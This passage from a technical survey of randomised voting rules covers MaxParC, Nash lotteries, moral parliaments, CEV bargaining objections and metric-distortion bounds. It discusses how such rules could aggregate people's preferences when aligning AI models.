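| MaxParC | Proof of a strong Nash equilibrium | Proof of a strong Nash equilibrium |

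The MaxParC proofs cover three groups like those in the last example, provided the compromise is valuable enough. The 2020 preprint also covers more groups and coalitions of individual voters, but only when there is a single compromise and voters don't care which of the other groups' favourites wins. Heitzig and colleagues mention a case with several partial compromises in which the ballots are coalition-proof but not a strong equilibrium. Coalition-proofness is a weaker property because it only rules out joint deviations that the deviating voters would stick to.

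These ballots aren't honest in the ordinary sense. A voter who values C at 0.8 may rate it at 55 under the Nash Lottery and at 1 under MaxParC. MaxParC ratings are conditions rather than measures of value, so a 1 isn't exactly a lie, but it would be wrong to read it as a lack of enthusiasm. Both rules give voters a reason to rate their favourite at 100, but voters' ratings of other options are mostly strategic.

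Other sets of ballots are stable too. If everyone rates their own favourite at 100 and everything else at 0, no individual can do better under MaxParC by changing her ballot, and the group gets the draw. This isn't a strong equilibrium, because all 100 people could do better by changing their ballots together, but strangers who can't communicate may well end up there.

### Simulated and real voters

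Heitzig and colleagues compared ten rules on almost 3 million simulated decisions. The 2020 preprint details the design of an earlier run. Each decision had 9 to 999 voters and three to nine options. The researchers also made a second version of each decision, replacing one option with a purpose-built compromise. Some simulated voters were honest, and some lazily backed only their favourite. Others reacted to opinion polls, tried out changes to their ballots, or coordinated with voters who had the same favourite. After the first vote, some voters could revise their ballots over 100 rounds.

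Average satisfaction, on a scale from 0% for a voter's least preferred option to 100% for her favourite, was 61% under MaxParC and the Nash Lottery, 57% under random dictatorship, and about 67% under most deterministic rules. Measured by entropy, MaxParC was about 56% as random as random dictatorship, and the Nash Lottery was 77% as random. On average, the most likely option had a 69% chance of winning under MaxParC and a 56% chance under the Nash Lottery.

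Heitzig and colleagues found that MaxParC produced a certain winner in only about 19% of decisions, and the Nash Lottery in 11%. These figures only weakly support their conclusion that MaxParC makes coin flips rare. Lazy voters are probably part of the reason the percentages are so low, because someone who rates only her favourite never joins a compromise.

In the simulations, strategic voters gained no clear advantage over lazy ones under any rule. This is mildly reassuring, but the strategic voters followed fixed procedures, and groups with different favourites couldn't plan together. The simulations therefore didn't test the joint deviations that the strong equilibrium proofs rule out.

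The researchers also ran an online experiment in 2021 with 616 people, in groups of five, with simulated players filling empty places. Participants voted on how to divide money, first in eight rounds of plurality voting and then in eight rounds of MaxParC. Average earnings were similar, at 36.3 points a round under plurality and 35.5 under MaxParC. When participants could choose the rule for two more rounds, 32% chose MaxParC, fewer than the 44.8% that the researchers predicted for people who cared only about their own earnings. People who were more often in the majority preferred plurality, and so did those who found MaxParC difficult. More risk-averse participants gave the full compromise higher ratings, which fits the idea that the threat of a random draw encourages agreement.

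### What an AI developer would need

Heitzig and colleagues also provide open-source code for an online tool that lets groups make decisions with MaxParC. They don't discuss AI, but they recommend their rules for frequent, low-stakes decisions, where wins and losses even out over time. That description suits choosing between candidate answers to thousands of prompts better than choosing a model's constitution, which happens rarely and has high stakes.

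Both rules need every participant to rate every option. RLHF comparisons don't provide these ratings, because knowing that someone prefers A to C doesn't show whether she prefers C to the draw. Nobody could rate every answer a chatbot might give, so a developer would have to predict most of the ratings, as Conitzer and colleagues suggest for other voting rules. But the equilibrium arguments assume that voters choose their ratings for each decision. A participant whose ratings train a predictor can only choose a general habit, such as rating compromises low, and nobody has shown that the same ballots would be stable in that setting. MaxParC adds another problem because its ratings depend on how many others will agree as well as on what the participant values.

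These lotteries also need a compromise among the options. A language model could draft some, but the best compromise may span several decisions. Maya, who badly wanted full medical answers, and Tom, who badly wanted political jokes, both did better with a model that always provided both than with the draw. If people like Maya and Tom made up 75% and 25% of the voters and chose between whole policies, the threat of the draw would give both groups a reason to accept that compromise. If they voted on the medical query and the joke separately, they would have no compromise to vote for, because each query has only two possible answers. A developer might therefore have to put whole policies to the vote, which means fewer decisions with higher stakes.

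## Moral theories, or all of humanity, as the voters

Lotteries that reward compromise work best when voters can bargain over many decisions at once, which is hard for thousands of strangers but not for imaginary voters. Philosophers first used imaginary voters to work out how a person should act when they don't know which moral theory is right. They pictured delegates for each theory who bargain in the belief that a random draw will settle any disagreement. Writers on AI have since extended the idea to whole populations, with a delegate for every living person.

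### A parliament of moral theories

Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how probable the person thinks it is. The delegates trade support and then vote. They act as if an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, because otherwise a theory with 51% of the delegates could ignore all the others. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins, so the person gets the bargaining that a lottery encourages without the drawback of actually choosing at random.

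In Bostrom's example, a person gives 90% probability to egoism and 10% to total utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total happiness. The utilitarian delegates would give up their influence on most questions to win the few they consider most important. The person might then live selfishly but donate part of their income to research on threats to humanity's survival.

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, call the voting rule proportional chances voting. After a period of negotiation, each delegate votes for one option, and each option's chance of winning is its share of the votes. They use chance so that a minority always keeps some influence and even a large majority has a reason to offer concessions, since every vote for an option the majority hates makes that option more likely to win. MaxParC relies on the same threat. The probabilities are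 calculated as in random dictatorship, but Newberry and Ord reject that name because a delegate may have agreed to vote for a compromise. Like Bostrom, they would let the most popular option win in the end, since a real draw could pick something that almost every delegate rejects.

They illustrate the parliament with Kira, who is choosing dinner and is unsure how much animals matter. She would most enjoy the pork pie, then the linguine with clams, then the lentil curry.

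| Theory | Delegates | Dishes it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare matters | 40 | Pork pie |
| The welfare of vertebrates matters too | 30 | Clams |
| The welfare of all animals matters | 10 | Curry |
| Eating pork is always wrong | 20 | Clams or curry |

Newberry and Ord think the parliament would most plausibly choose the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it. But bargaining over this one dinner wouldn't produce that result. Curry is the last choice of the 40 human-welfare delegates, so they would prefer any draw to accepting it for certain. They would vote for it only in exchange for votes on some other question.

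The delegates' mistaken belief can also do harm. Suppose the 20 delegates who oppose pork vote for the curry. The pork pie then has 40 votes and the other two dishes have 30 each, so Kira eats the pie, which 60 delegates consider wrong. The 20 could have prevented this by voting for the clams, but they think a dish's share of the votes is its chance of being chosen, so they expect the pie to have a 40% chance either way.

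Newberry and Ord admit that the parliament faces a dilemma about how much to decide at once. If it takes one question at a time, it may choose a series of actions that every theory ranks below another series. Its choices between pairs of options can also form a cycle, as majority votes do. A single vote on all of a person's future decisions would solve both problems, but nobody could work out the result. An AI developer choosing between whole policies and separate queries for Maya and Tom would face the same dilemma.

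### Drawing a theory at random

Jacobs and Heitzig have proposed a model of moral uncertainty called sortition, or choosing by lot, which uses a real draw and no bargaining. Someone who is 50% confident in utilitarianism, 30% in virtue ethics and 20% in Kantianism makes each decision by drawing one theory at random, with those probabilities, and following it. This is random dictatorship with theories as the voters.

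Sortition never requires her to compare what is at stake under different theories, and a theory doesn't gain influence by implying that everything is enormously important. It also doesn't matter how she divides theories into versions, though it would if she always followed her most probable theory. Newberry and Ord describe a person who is 90% sure of utilitarianism but splits that confidence evenly between ten versions of it. Each version gets 9%, so under that rule she follows egoism, to which she gives 10%.

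The model has trouble with indifferent theories. Suppose one theory permits both punching someone and not punching him, while every other theory forbids the punch. Drawing the permissive theory then leaves the choice open. Jacobs and Heitzig consider passing the remaining options to a second randomly chosen theory, as random serial dictatorship does with voters. This rules out the punch, but only if the first theory is exactly indifferent. If that theory ranks the punch very slightly higher, the punch is chosen whenever the theory is drawn, however terrible the result is according to the others. If delegates could bargain, the others could easily win that theory's vote with a small concession.

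They also consider averaging the theories' ratings with random weights and choosing the option with the highest average. If every theory rates option A below option B, A can then never win. But this requires putting all the theories' ratings on a common scale, which sortition was meant to avoid.

### Agents trained to vote for their theory

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) replaced imagined delegates with trained ones. They used small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent intervenes and harms someone else. One learning program voted on behalf of utilitarianism, which counted all harm, and another on behalf of deontology, which here counted only the harm the agent caused.

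In their first method, Nash voting, each program has an equal budget of votes. At every step it can spend votes for or against each possible action. The agent weights each program's votes by the probability of that program's theory, then takes the action with the highest total. The two programs train against each other, each to get the best results for its own theory over a whole episode. Ideally they reach a Nash equilibrium.

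When the agent faced a single choice between letting the trolley hit $X$ people and diverting it towards one, the more probable theory always won, whether $X$ was 2 or much larger. Saving votes had no benefit, so both programs spent all of theirs. When each episode contained two such choices and the programs had no advance information about how serious the second would be, they saved some votes, and the size of $X$ affected the outcome.

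Another experiment offered a compromise. The table shows how each theory rated the three actions.

| Action | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|
| Push a large man into the trolley's path | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing, so that it hits $X$ people | $-X$ | 0 |

With Nash voting, the agent almost never diverted the trolley, even when the theories were almost equally probable. The program with slightly more weight could always secure the action its theory ranked highest. Ecoffet and Lehman blame tactical voting for both failures. In a further test that supports this explanation, the agent sometimes chose the compromise when they trained each program without information about which theory it was competing against. Training was also often unstable, and in some cases a stable equilibrium may not exist.

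Their remedy, variance voting, takes the choice of votes away from the programs. The system calculates how good each action is according to each theory and converts the results to a common scale. For a single decision, the agent picks the action $a$ that maximises

$$\sum_i C_i\,\frac{Q_i(a)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i},$$

where $C_i$ is the probability of theory $i$, $Q_i(a)$ is its rating of the action, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of its ratings. (Ecoffet and Lehman average the variance over all the situations the agent might meet, which makes the method respond to what is at stake in each.) If $X$ is 10 and the theories are equally probable, diverting the trolley scores 0.49, doing nothing −0.21 and pushing the man −0.27, so the compromise wins.

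However, an option that nobody wants can change the result. In the simpler choice between harming one person and letting the trolley hit ten, with 60% probability on utilitarianism, variance voting diverts the trolley. If the agent also has a doomsday button, which utilitarianism rates at −300 and deontology at −10, utilitarianism's ratings become so spread out that the difference between one victim and ten almost disappears, and the agent does nothing. Anyone who can add options can therefore influence the outcome without misreporting any preferences. Nash voting didn't have this problem in the experiments.

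Ecoffet and Lehman note that it is easier to compute what a theory prefers than to get honest preferences out of people. Variance voting would reward lying if it were applied to people's reports. Ana values the three medical answers at 1, 0.7 and 0, and after rescaling, the full answer is 0.72 ahead of the cautious one. If she claims that the cautious answer is worth 0, the gap grows to 2.12, which almost triples her influence on the choice between those two answers.

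### Every living person as a voter

Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* argues for a parliamentary approach to aligning AI. The most ambitious version builds on Yudkowsky's proposal for a superintelligent AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI would do what existing humans would want if they knew what the AI knew, could consider all the arguments and understood themselves better, to the extent that most of them would then agree. Someone who wants revenge on an enemy, for instance, might no longer want it after thinking through what revenge does to a society.

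People may still disagree after all this. In the parliamentary version, each person's idealised self has a delegate, and the delegates bargain and vote on what the AI should do. A minority that cares intensely about one issue, such as protecting animals, can use its influence on that issue without having to outvote everyone. As in Bostrom's parliament, the delegates bargain as if a random dictator would decide whenever they failed to agree.

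In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg (2023) objects that this fallback gives power to people who want to hurt others. He imagines a few fanatics who sincerely believe that everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst possible punishment. Their delegates would vote for that punishment, since even a few votes seem to give it a chance. Everyone else's delegates would accept a lesser punishment to avoid it.

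Suppose there are 99 ordinary people and one fanatic, who value the possible futures as follows.

| Outcome | Each ordinary person | The fanatic |
|---|---|---|
| A good future | 1 | 0 |
| Lesser punishment of the 99 | −5 | 0.5 |
| Maximum punishment of the 99 | −1,000 | 1 |
| The draw (99% good future, 1% maximum punishment) | −9.01 | 0.01 |

All 100 delegates prefer the lesser punishment to the draw. If the fanatic's delegate insists on the lesser punishment, all 100 may vote for it, although 99 of the people they represent would have chosen the good future. The fanatic isn't bluffing or misreporting, so a strategyproof rule would not help.

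The table shows what the 99 would accept, but they might get better terms, since the fanatic's delegate would also prefer a much smaller concession to the draw. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply the Nash bargaining solution, which also underlies the Nash Lottery, to moral theories. Their version, which works for people as well, maximises

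$$\prod_i (u_i-d_i)^{p_i},$$

where $u_i$ is what party $i$ gets from the agreement, $d_i$ is what it gets if the talks fail, and $p_i$ is its weight. If the delegates can agree on a lottery between the good future and the lesser punishment, the formula gives the punishment a chance of just under 4%. But if the maximum punishment is worth −60,000 instead of −1,000, the lesser punishment becomes certain. The draw is then so frightening that the difference between the good future and the lesser punishment hardly counts. Cederborg's argument depends on this, because he assumes that a sufficiently clever AI could always devise something far worse.

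The smaller the hostile group, the worse its threat must be. If the group's share of the population is $s$, the draw is worse for everyone else than a future worth nothing when the maximum punishment is more than $(1-s)/s$ times as bad as the good future is good. For one person in a hundred, that is 99 times. A later review, posted with Cederborg's article, suggests that the problem could arise among five people, one of them a sadist. In that case, the punishment would need to be only four times as bad. A single fanatic among eight billion people would need a punishment about eight billion times as bad. If there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be for someone, a small enough group could gain very little from its threat.

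### Repairs and replies

Cederborg's own fix is to let people influence which preferences about them count. A preference about someone would count only if it expresses concern for that person's well-being or if that person would approve of the AI taking it into account. In the example, the AI would ignore the fanatic's wish to punish the others, so his delegate would have no reason to vote for either punishment.

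Cederborg offers this as a class of designs and argues that any common-sense reading of the rule removes the threat. Borderline cases look harder than he suggests. A fanatic may believe that punishment saves souls and so call it concern for the heretics' well-being. A victim's wish to see a violent attacker locked up might not count, since it isn't concern for the attacker and the attacker may not approve.

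One could instead change what happens if bargaining fails. Besides the random dictator, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list several possible fallbacks, such as doing nothing or giving each party the worst available outcome by its own standards. In the original example, the formula makes the lesser punishment certain if the fallback is everyone's worst outcome. If the fallback is doing nothing, worth 0 to all 100 people, the chance of the lesser punishment is only about 0.2%. But that fallback favours people who are content with things as they are, because a party that gains little from an agreement is in a strong bargaining position. Letting the majority decide would protect the 99, but as Cederborg notes, it would also let any narrow majority do whatever it liked to everyone else.

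Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, writing that it is more than enough reason not to use a random dictator as the starting point for negotiations. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, shouldn't be trusted to implement the proposal.

The same page describes a safeguard in case most people turn out to be selfish enough to approve of enslaving artificial minds. The idealised selves of those who contributed to building the AI would accept or reject the overall result. If they rejected it, the AI would repeat the process without the parts of people's decision-making that would ignore others' welfare if given unchecked power. This would probably exclude the fanatic too. The drawback is that the contributors get a veto that nobody else has.

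The review posted with Cederborg's article also expresses doubt that a real superintelligence would have goals as tidy as those of the parliamentary version. This doubt makes the example less useful as a prediction, but it doesn't answer the objection to the design. Today's developers aren't building such a system, but that doesn't answer the objection either, because Arbital presents it as a goal for a later AI, after a more limited one has dealt with the immediate dangers.

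### Misreporting to a system that infers values

The designer of an imaginary parliament can stipulate that the delegates are honest. Newberry and Ord point out that this avoids the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, just as stipulating that the delegates are ignorant avoids the need for a real draw. Arbital's safeguard is similar. If an idealised person worries about the contributors' veto, the AI deletes the worry and continues without it.

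When the delegates represent real people, though, the AI must learn those people's values from what they say and do. Anyone who expects this can act as if she had different values. An RLHF labeler who exaggerates her consistency is already doing this.

Inference from everyday behaviour is harder to manipulate than a questionnaire. Someone who wanted to appear devoted to animal welfare would have to give up meat or donate money, perhaps for years, rather than just tick a box. The incentive to pretend would depend on the stakes. Few people would change their diet to influence a chatbot's tone, but many might do so to influence an AI that would shape the rest of history. A system that understood people well enough might detect the pretence, as idealised volition assumes it would, but none of these works tests whether an actual system could.

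People can manipulate the weights of moral theories in the same way. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that a designer might set these weights by surveying the people affected. If the designer averages the answers, someone who is 60% confident in utilitarianism can report 100%, just as the rater in the first section reported 0 instead of 3. Computing each theory's preferences perfectly would not prevent this.

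People can also change what they really value. A movement that expected an AI to give intense preferences more weight could teach its members to care more intensely. If the fallback were a random dictator, sincere hostility towards outsiders would increase the movement's bargaining power. The movement would gain even though the AI inferred its members' values correctly. Idealising people's values might undo some of this, if the members would abandon the hostility once they knew more, but it wouldn't undo changes that survive reflection.

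Finally, someone has to decide whose values the AI will infer. One comment on the Arbital page gives the hypothetical example of a rich person who wants each person's values weighted by their current influence, and a parent of many children who wants future generations counted. Each would gain if their rule were adopted, without hiding anything about what they value.

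## What randomised rules cost in welfare and fairness

Even when everyone votes honestly, a voting rule can produce a bad decision. Theorists compare rules by their *distortion*, the worst-case ratio between the total welfare of the best option and the total welfare a rule achieves. A rule with a distortion of 1 always finds the best option, and a rule with a distortion of 3 may achieve only a third of the best total. The distortion of random dictatorship is either infinite or just under 3, depending on what one assumes about people's preferences.

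### A strong interest against a weak one

Suppose 100 people decide whether a chatbot should answer in plain text or in decorated tables. Five of them use screen readers, which handle the tables badly, and value plain text at 30 each. The other 95 prefer tables, but value them at only 0.1 each. Plain text is worth 150 in total and tables 9.5. Random dictatorship picks plain text 5% of the time, for an expected total of about 16.5, or 11% of the best possible. A majority vote would do even worse because it would always pick tables.

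The result looks even worse when welfare is measured as improvement over a coin flip, as Wojtowicz and colleagues do. A coin flip between the two formats is worth about 80, so the best choice is 70 better than the coin flip, while random dictatorship is 63 worse. They prove that, whatever chances the developer gives the participants, some set of preferences leaves random dictatorship with an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible improvement, so its distortion is unbounded.

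The proof gives one person a strong preference for some pattern of answers and everyone else a weak preference for the opposite pattern. Everyone also has a tiny shared interest in something else. When the developer adds up these preferences, the two sides of the dispute cancel out and only the shared interest remains, so the best model serves that interest. But each person's ideal model is determined almost entirely by their side of the dispute, so drawing one of these models at random does almost nothing for the shared interest.

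The earlier figure of $1/k$ of the best welfare with $k$ labelers doesn't apply here. It relies on every outcome being worth at least zero to everyone, but value here is measured as improvement over coin flips, which can be negative.

The loss can only be large if people's preferences differ a lot. If $\lambda_n$ is participant $n$'s chance of being the dictator, $\theta_n$ her weights and $\bar\theta$ the average weights, the loss is at most

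$$D\sum_n\lambda_n\lVert\theta_n-\bar\theta\rVert,$$

where $D$ is the greatest distance between two impacts that models can achieve. On the four sets of recorded choices described earlier, random dictatorship lost between 16% and 42%.

Theorists often avoid infinite distortion by rescaling each person's utilities to add up to 1. *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (Shah, 2026) reports that with $m$ options, the best deterministic rule then has a distortion of order $m^2$, and the best randomised rule one of order $\sqrt m$. With 100 options, that is roughly 10,000 against 10, ignoring constant factors. But rescaling also removes differences in how much the outcome matters to each person. In the chatbot example, each screen-reader user would count the same as everyone else, and tables would become the best choice by 95 to 5.

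### When distance measures the cost

A different approach places people and options in a space and treats the distance $d(i,x)$ between person $i$ and option $x$ as the cost of $x$ to her. The rule sees only rankings, in which closer options come first. If it picks $x$ with probability $p(x)$, its *metric distortion* is the largest possible value of

$$\frac{\sum_i\sum_x p(x)\,d(i,x)}{\min_x\sum_i d(i,x)}$$

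over all rankings and all distances that fit them.

Suppose two people disagree about two options, A and B, which are a distance of 2 apart. We can't tell from their rankings alone whether either person cares more. If a deterministic rule picks A, A's supporter may be halfway between the options and B's supporter exactly at B. The total distance from the two people is then 1 + 2 = 3 for A and 1 for B. If the rule picks B, the positions may be reversed. So no deterministic rule can have a distortion below 3, whereas a coin flip gives a total distance of 2 on average.

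The triangle inequality limits how badly random dictatorship can do. If $X$ is the best option and the draw picks person $i$, whose favourite is $f_i$, the cost to any person $j$ is

$$d(j,f_i)\le d(j,X)+d(X,i)+d(i,f_i)\le d(j,X)+2\,d(i,X).$$

Averaging over $i$ and $j$ gives at most three times the cost of $X$. The bound falls slightly because the person drawn gets her own favourite, and *Randomized Social Choice Functions Under Metric Preferences* (2015) gives the exact bound for $n$ people as $3-2/n$. One example that reaches this bound has 99 people at $X$ and one person halfway between $X$ and $Y$ who leans very slightly towards $Y$. If the options are 2 apart, $X$ costs 1 in total and $Y$ costs 199. Random dictatorship picks $Y$ 1% of the time, so its expected cost is 2.98.

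The distance assumption keeps this figure low by excluding cases like the screen readers. Someone who barely minds which of two options wins must be about equally far from both, so her distance from each is at least about half the distance between them. When a majority is nearly indifferent, even the best option is therefore far from many voters, and a bad choice is less bad compared with it.

| Rule | Metric distortion | Strategyproof? |
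|---|---|---|
| Fixed dictatorship, $n$ people | $2n-1$ | Yes |
| Best deterministic rules | 3 | No |
| Random dictatorship, $n$ people | $3-2/n$ | Yes |
| Maximal lottery | 3 | No |
| Maximal lottery mixed with a restricted random dictatorship (2024) | 2.753 | No |
| Equal mixture of maximal lottery and veto lottery (August 2026) | 2.5 | No |
| Best lottery from a generalised margin game (September 2026) | at most 2.1248 | No |

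*Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture* (2020) showed that a deterministic rule can achieve a distortion of 3. Plurality Veto, a later and simpler rule with the same distortion, starts by giving each option its first-choice votes. Voters then take turns removing one vote from their least favourite option that still has votes, and the last option left wins.

*Half Veto, Half Maximal Lottery, Five-halves Distortion* (Ye, 2026) turns this process into a lottery. All voters lower the scores of their least favourite remaining options at the same time, and each option's probability is proportional to its average score over the whole process. Of the 100 people in the earlier sections, 40 rank the policies A, B, C, 35 rank them B, C, A and 25 rank them C, B, A. With these rankings, this veto lottery gives A a 26.7% chance, B 57.7% and C 15.6%. The maximal lottery always picks B, so an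 equal mixture of the two lotteries gives B a 78.9% chance.

The two lotteries do worst in different cases. For any distance $t$, let $r$ be the share of voters who rank some option above another that is more than $t$ closer to the best option. In the hardest cases, the chance that a random voter is more than $t$ farther from the winner than from the best option is at most $\min(r,\tfrac12)$ under a maximal lottery and $r^2$ under the veto lottery. The average of these bounds never exceeds $\tfrac34 r$, which gives a distortion of $1+2\cdot\tfrac34=\tfrac52$. *An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem* (2026) reached the same figure independently.

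Shah obtained the distortion bound of 2.1441 by changing the game behind maximal lotteries. In the new game, one player draws several options at random from a lottery, the other names a single option, and a random voter picks her favourite of these. Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*, generalised this game further and lowered the bound to 2.1248. Little room for improvement remains, because *Metric Distortion Bounds for Randomized Social Choice* (2021) showed that no rule can guarantee a distortion below about 2.1126. The two newest proofs relied heavily on AI models for their main ideas, and some steps were checked by computer.

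No rule that beats random dictatorship can be strategyproof when many people vote. If everyone ranks X first, a rule with finite distortion must choose X, because they may all be located exactly at X, and any chance of choosing an option elsewhere would then make the distortion infinite. With three or more options, Gibbard's theorem implies that the only strategyproof rules that meet this condition are mixtures of dictatorships. Somebody has at least a $1/n$ chance of being the dictator, and if she is the undecided person in the example with 99 others, the distortion is at least $3-2/n$. Random dictatorship is therefore the best strategyproof rule by this measure, and *Improved Metric Distortion for Deterministic Social Choice Rules* (2019) likewise states that no strategyproof randomised rule can beat 3.

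Strategyproofness raises the worst-case cost from about 2.12 times the minimum to 3 times. This probably overstates the increase, because the 2.12 figure is based on the preferences people report, and the true cost could be higher if they vote strategically.

If the options lie on a line, a randomised rule can reduce the welfare loss without rewarding dishonest votes. Feldman, Fiat and Golomb (2015) show in *On Voting and Facility Location* that the median rule then has a distortion of 3, the lowest possible for a strategyproof deterministic rule. Their "spike" rule orders the votes and draws one at random, with fixed probabilities that are highest near the middle. It is also strategyproof, and its distortion is 2. It is a serious alternative to the median for decisions such as how many harmless requests a safety filter may block.

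Worst cases may also exaggerate the differences between rules. In *The Metric Distortion of Randomized Social Choice Functions*, Frank and Lederer (2024) applied five randomised rules, including random dictatorship and maximal lotteries, to simulated and real rankings. For each set of rankings, they calculated each rule's distortion under the worst distances consistent with those rankings. The rules had similar average distortion, well below their worst-case guarantees. The study predates the 2026 rules, but it suggests that choosing a rule for its distortion alone would often gain little.

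### The distortion of alignment methods

Modelling preferences as distances rules out many plausible ones. If one person likes two answers and a second person likes the first answer, the second person can't strongly dislike the other answer. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) therefore allows any utilities between 0 and 1, and assumes that a person picks answer $x$ over $y$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(x)-u(y)))$, where $\beta$ measures how consistently people follow their preferences. People with weak preferences choose less consistently, so the comparisons contain some information about how much they care.

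But this information is incomplete. Suppose $\beta=5$ and just under 20% of people value answer $a$ at 1 and every other answer at 0. Everyone else values $a$ at 0 and the other answers at 0.1. Then $a$ wins half its comparisons with each of the others, so it looks no better than them, although its average utility is about 2.5 times as high. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can find $a$ except by luck, however many people take part.

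Gölz and colleagues prove that when there are many answers and each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

which is about 2.5 for $\beta=5$ and 5 for $\beta=10$. Nash learning from human feedback, the method that produces a maximal lottery, achieves exactly this figure. Ordinary RLHF does worse. Its distortion is at least about $\beta$ when $\beta$ is large, and at most the square of the expression above.

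Those figures for RLHF assume no limit on how far training can move the model from its starting point. With a limit, the distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$. Suppose $\beta=10$ and two people in 10,000 value answer $b$ at 1 and answers $a$ and $c$ at 0. The rest value $c$ at 1, $a$ at 0.1 and $b$ at 0. If nearly all the comparisons involving $a$ or $b$ are against $c$, both almost always lose, but $b$ wins slightly more often because of its two supporters. RLHF therefore gives $b$ a higher score than $a$. If the starting model almost never produces $c$ and training can't change that, only $a$ and $b$ are left, and RLHF selects $b$, even though its average utility is one five-hundredth of $a$'s.

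A developer who cares only about average welfare thus has a good reason to prefer the maximal lottery to RLHF. But the welfare guarantee assumes that raters report their real preferences, and under maximal lotteries they can gain by lying when majorities conflict.

### Before and after the draw

Average welfare doesn't show who wins and who loses. Suppose 70 people want one policy and 30 want another, and each person values their favourite at 1 and the other at 0. The 30 never get their policy under majority rule, but have a 30% chance of getting it under random dictatorship. Average welfare falls from 0.7 to 0.58, but the gap between the two groups' expected welfare narrows from 1 to 0.4.

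This looks like a fair exchange *ex ante*, before the draw, because each person has the same influence and nobody loses merely because she belongs to the smaller group. It looks much worse *ex post*, after the draw. One group still gets everything and the other nothing, and 30% of the time the larger group loses. On average, 42 people lose instead of 30.

Defenders of the *ex ante* view say that when people have equal claims to something they can't share, a fair chance is itself worth having. The economist Peter Diamond made this point in 1967 against John Harsanyi, who had argued that a rational society should maximise a weighted sum of utilities. If two people equally want one indivisible thing, the sum is the same whether society flips a coin or gives it to one of them. Diamond thought the coin flip was better because it gives the other person a fair chance. Participants who don't yet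 know whether they will be in the minority may also prefer a rule that always leaves a minority some influence.

The *ex post* reply is that people have to live with the outcome, and having had a chance of a better one doesn't help them. The developer could have chosen outright any policy that the draw may pick. If it would be wrong to impose that policy on 70 people by decree, the supporters of the draw must explain why a 30% chance of imposing it is acceptable. They can answer that the decree would be wrong because it ignores the 70, whereas the draw gives them their due weight. This answer is good when both policies are tolerable, but weak when either would do serious harm.

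*Ex post* quality can also be measured, by the total distance between the voters and the option drawn. In the example where 99 people stand at X, random dictatorship may pick an option whose total distance is 199 times that of the best one. *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (Cai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) proves that every option a maximal lottery might pick has a total distance less than 8.124 times the minimum. It also shows that a rule can bring the average ratio below 3 by publishing a short list, whose length doesn't depend on the number of voters or options, and drawing from it with equal chances. The improvement is tiny and unspecified, but people could inspect everything on the list before the draw, which may matter more to them than the average.

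A developer can also limit people's losses directly. Wojtowicz and colleagues maximise total welfare while ensuring that nobody falls below a chosen floor, such as the welfare that person would get from coin flips. On the Community Alignment data, this removed the worst losses, and most of the resulting loss in total welfare came from a few annotators whose floors were hard to meet. Protecting the worst-off person, as MaxMin-RLHF does, is a special case of this method, so a floor can give people the same reason to pretend to be badly off.

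### One draw or a fresh draw for each query

Much of the conflict between the two views can disappear because an AI model answers so many queries. Suppose the 70 and the 30 disagree about 1,000 queries of equal importance. If the developer draws one person and keeps her policy, the minority has a 30% chance of winning all 1,000 and a 70% chance of winning none. If the developer makes a fresh draw for each query, the minority wins 300 on average, and between about 272 and 328 95% of the time. Expected welfare is the same either way if utilities are linear, but a fresh draw for each query makes the actual result nearly proportional too.

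Making a separate draw for each answer helps people who care about the model's answers as a whole. It does less for a user who asks one important question, since she gets a single answer. If half the draws favour a full answer to a question about a drug and half favour a very cautious one, two patients with the same illness may receive different advice on the same day. They had equal chances, but no relevant difference between them explains the different advice. With one draw for the whole model, both would get the same kind of answer, though it might be the kind most people oppose.

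Fresh draws also fail when a policy is only useful if the model follows it every time. Suppose 70% of participants want the model to refuse a certain request. A user it refuses can ask again, and within five attempts she has an 83% chance of getting an answer. The minority then gets its way on this request far more than 30% of the time. The equality of expected welfare no longer holds, because it assumes the draws don't affect what users ask.

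As a compromise, the developer could draw once for each topic and keep the result. Two users with the same question would get the same policy, and asking again wouldn't change it. With ten topics, a 30% minority would have about a 3% chance of winning none of them, compared with 70% under a single draw. Honest reporting would remain the best strategy under linear utilities, as long as the developer defined the topics without looking at the reports. But two very similar questions could still get different treatment if they fell under different topics.

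Developers can also make influence proportional without using chance. Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, study rules that score every item with one fixed set of weights, as in the Moral Machine proposal. They choose the weight vector that minimises the average squared angle to everyone's vectors, instead of taking the ordinary average. They prove that if items are spread evenly over all directions, a group with a share $\alpha$ of the population agrees with the resulting rankings on at least a share $\alpha$ of all pairs of items in the long run.

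With two groups, a 30% minority wins exactly 30% of the disputed cases, however much the groups disagree, whereas the ordinary average gave it less. The rule also always treats identical cases alike. But the minority loses the same cases every time, and these may include the ones it cares about most.

The angular average also rewards lying more than the ordinary average does. When the two groups' vectors are 90 degrees apart, the angular average is 27 degrees from the majority's vector. If the minority pretends to want almost the opposite of what the majority wants, the average moves to nearly 54 degrees, and the minority wins almost 60% of the real disputes instead of 30%. Under the ordinary average, its best lie gains it only about two percentage points. Random dictatorship would give the minority its 30% without rewarding the lie, but the developer would have to accept that chance decides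 which cases the minority wins.

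## Extremists, fake accounts and trust in the draw

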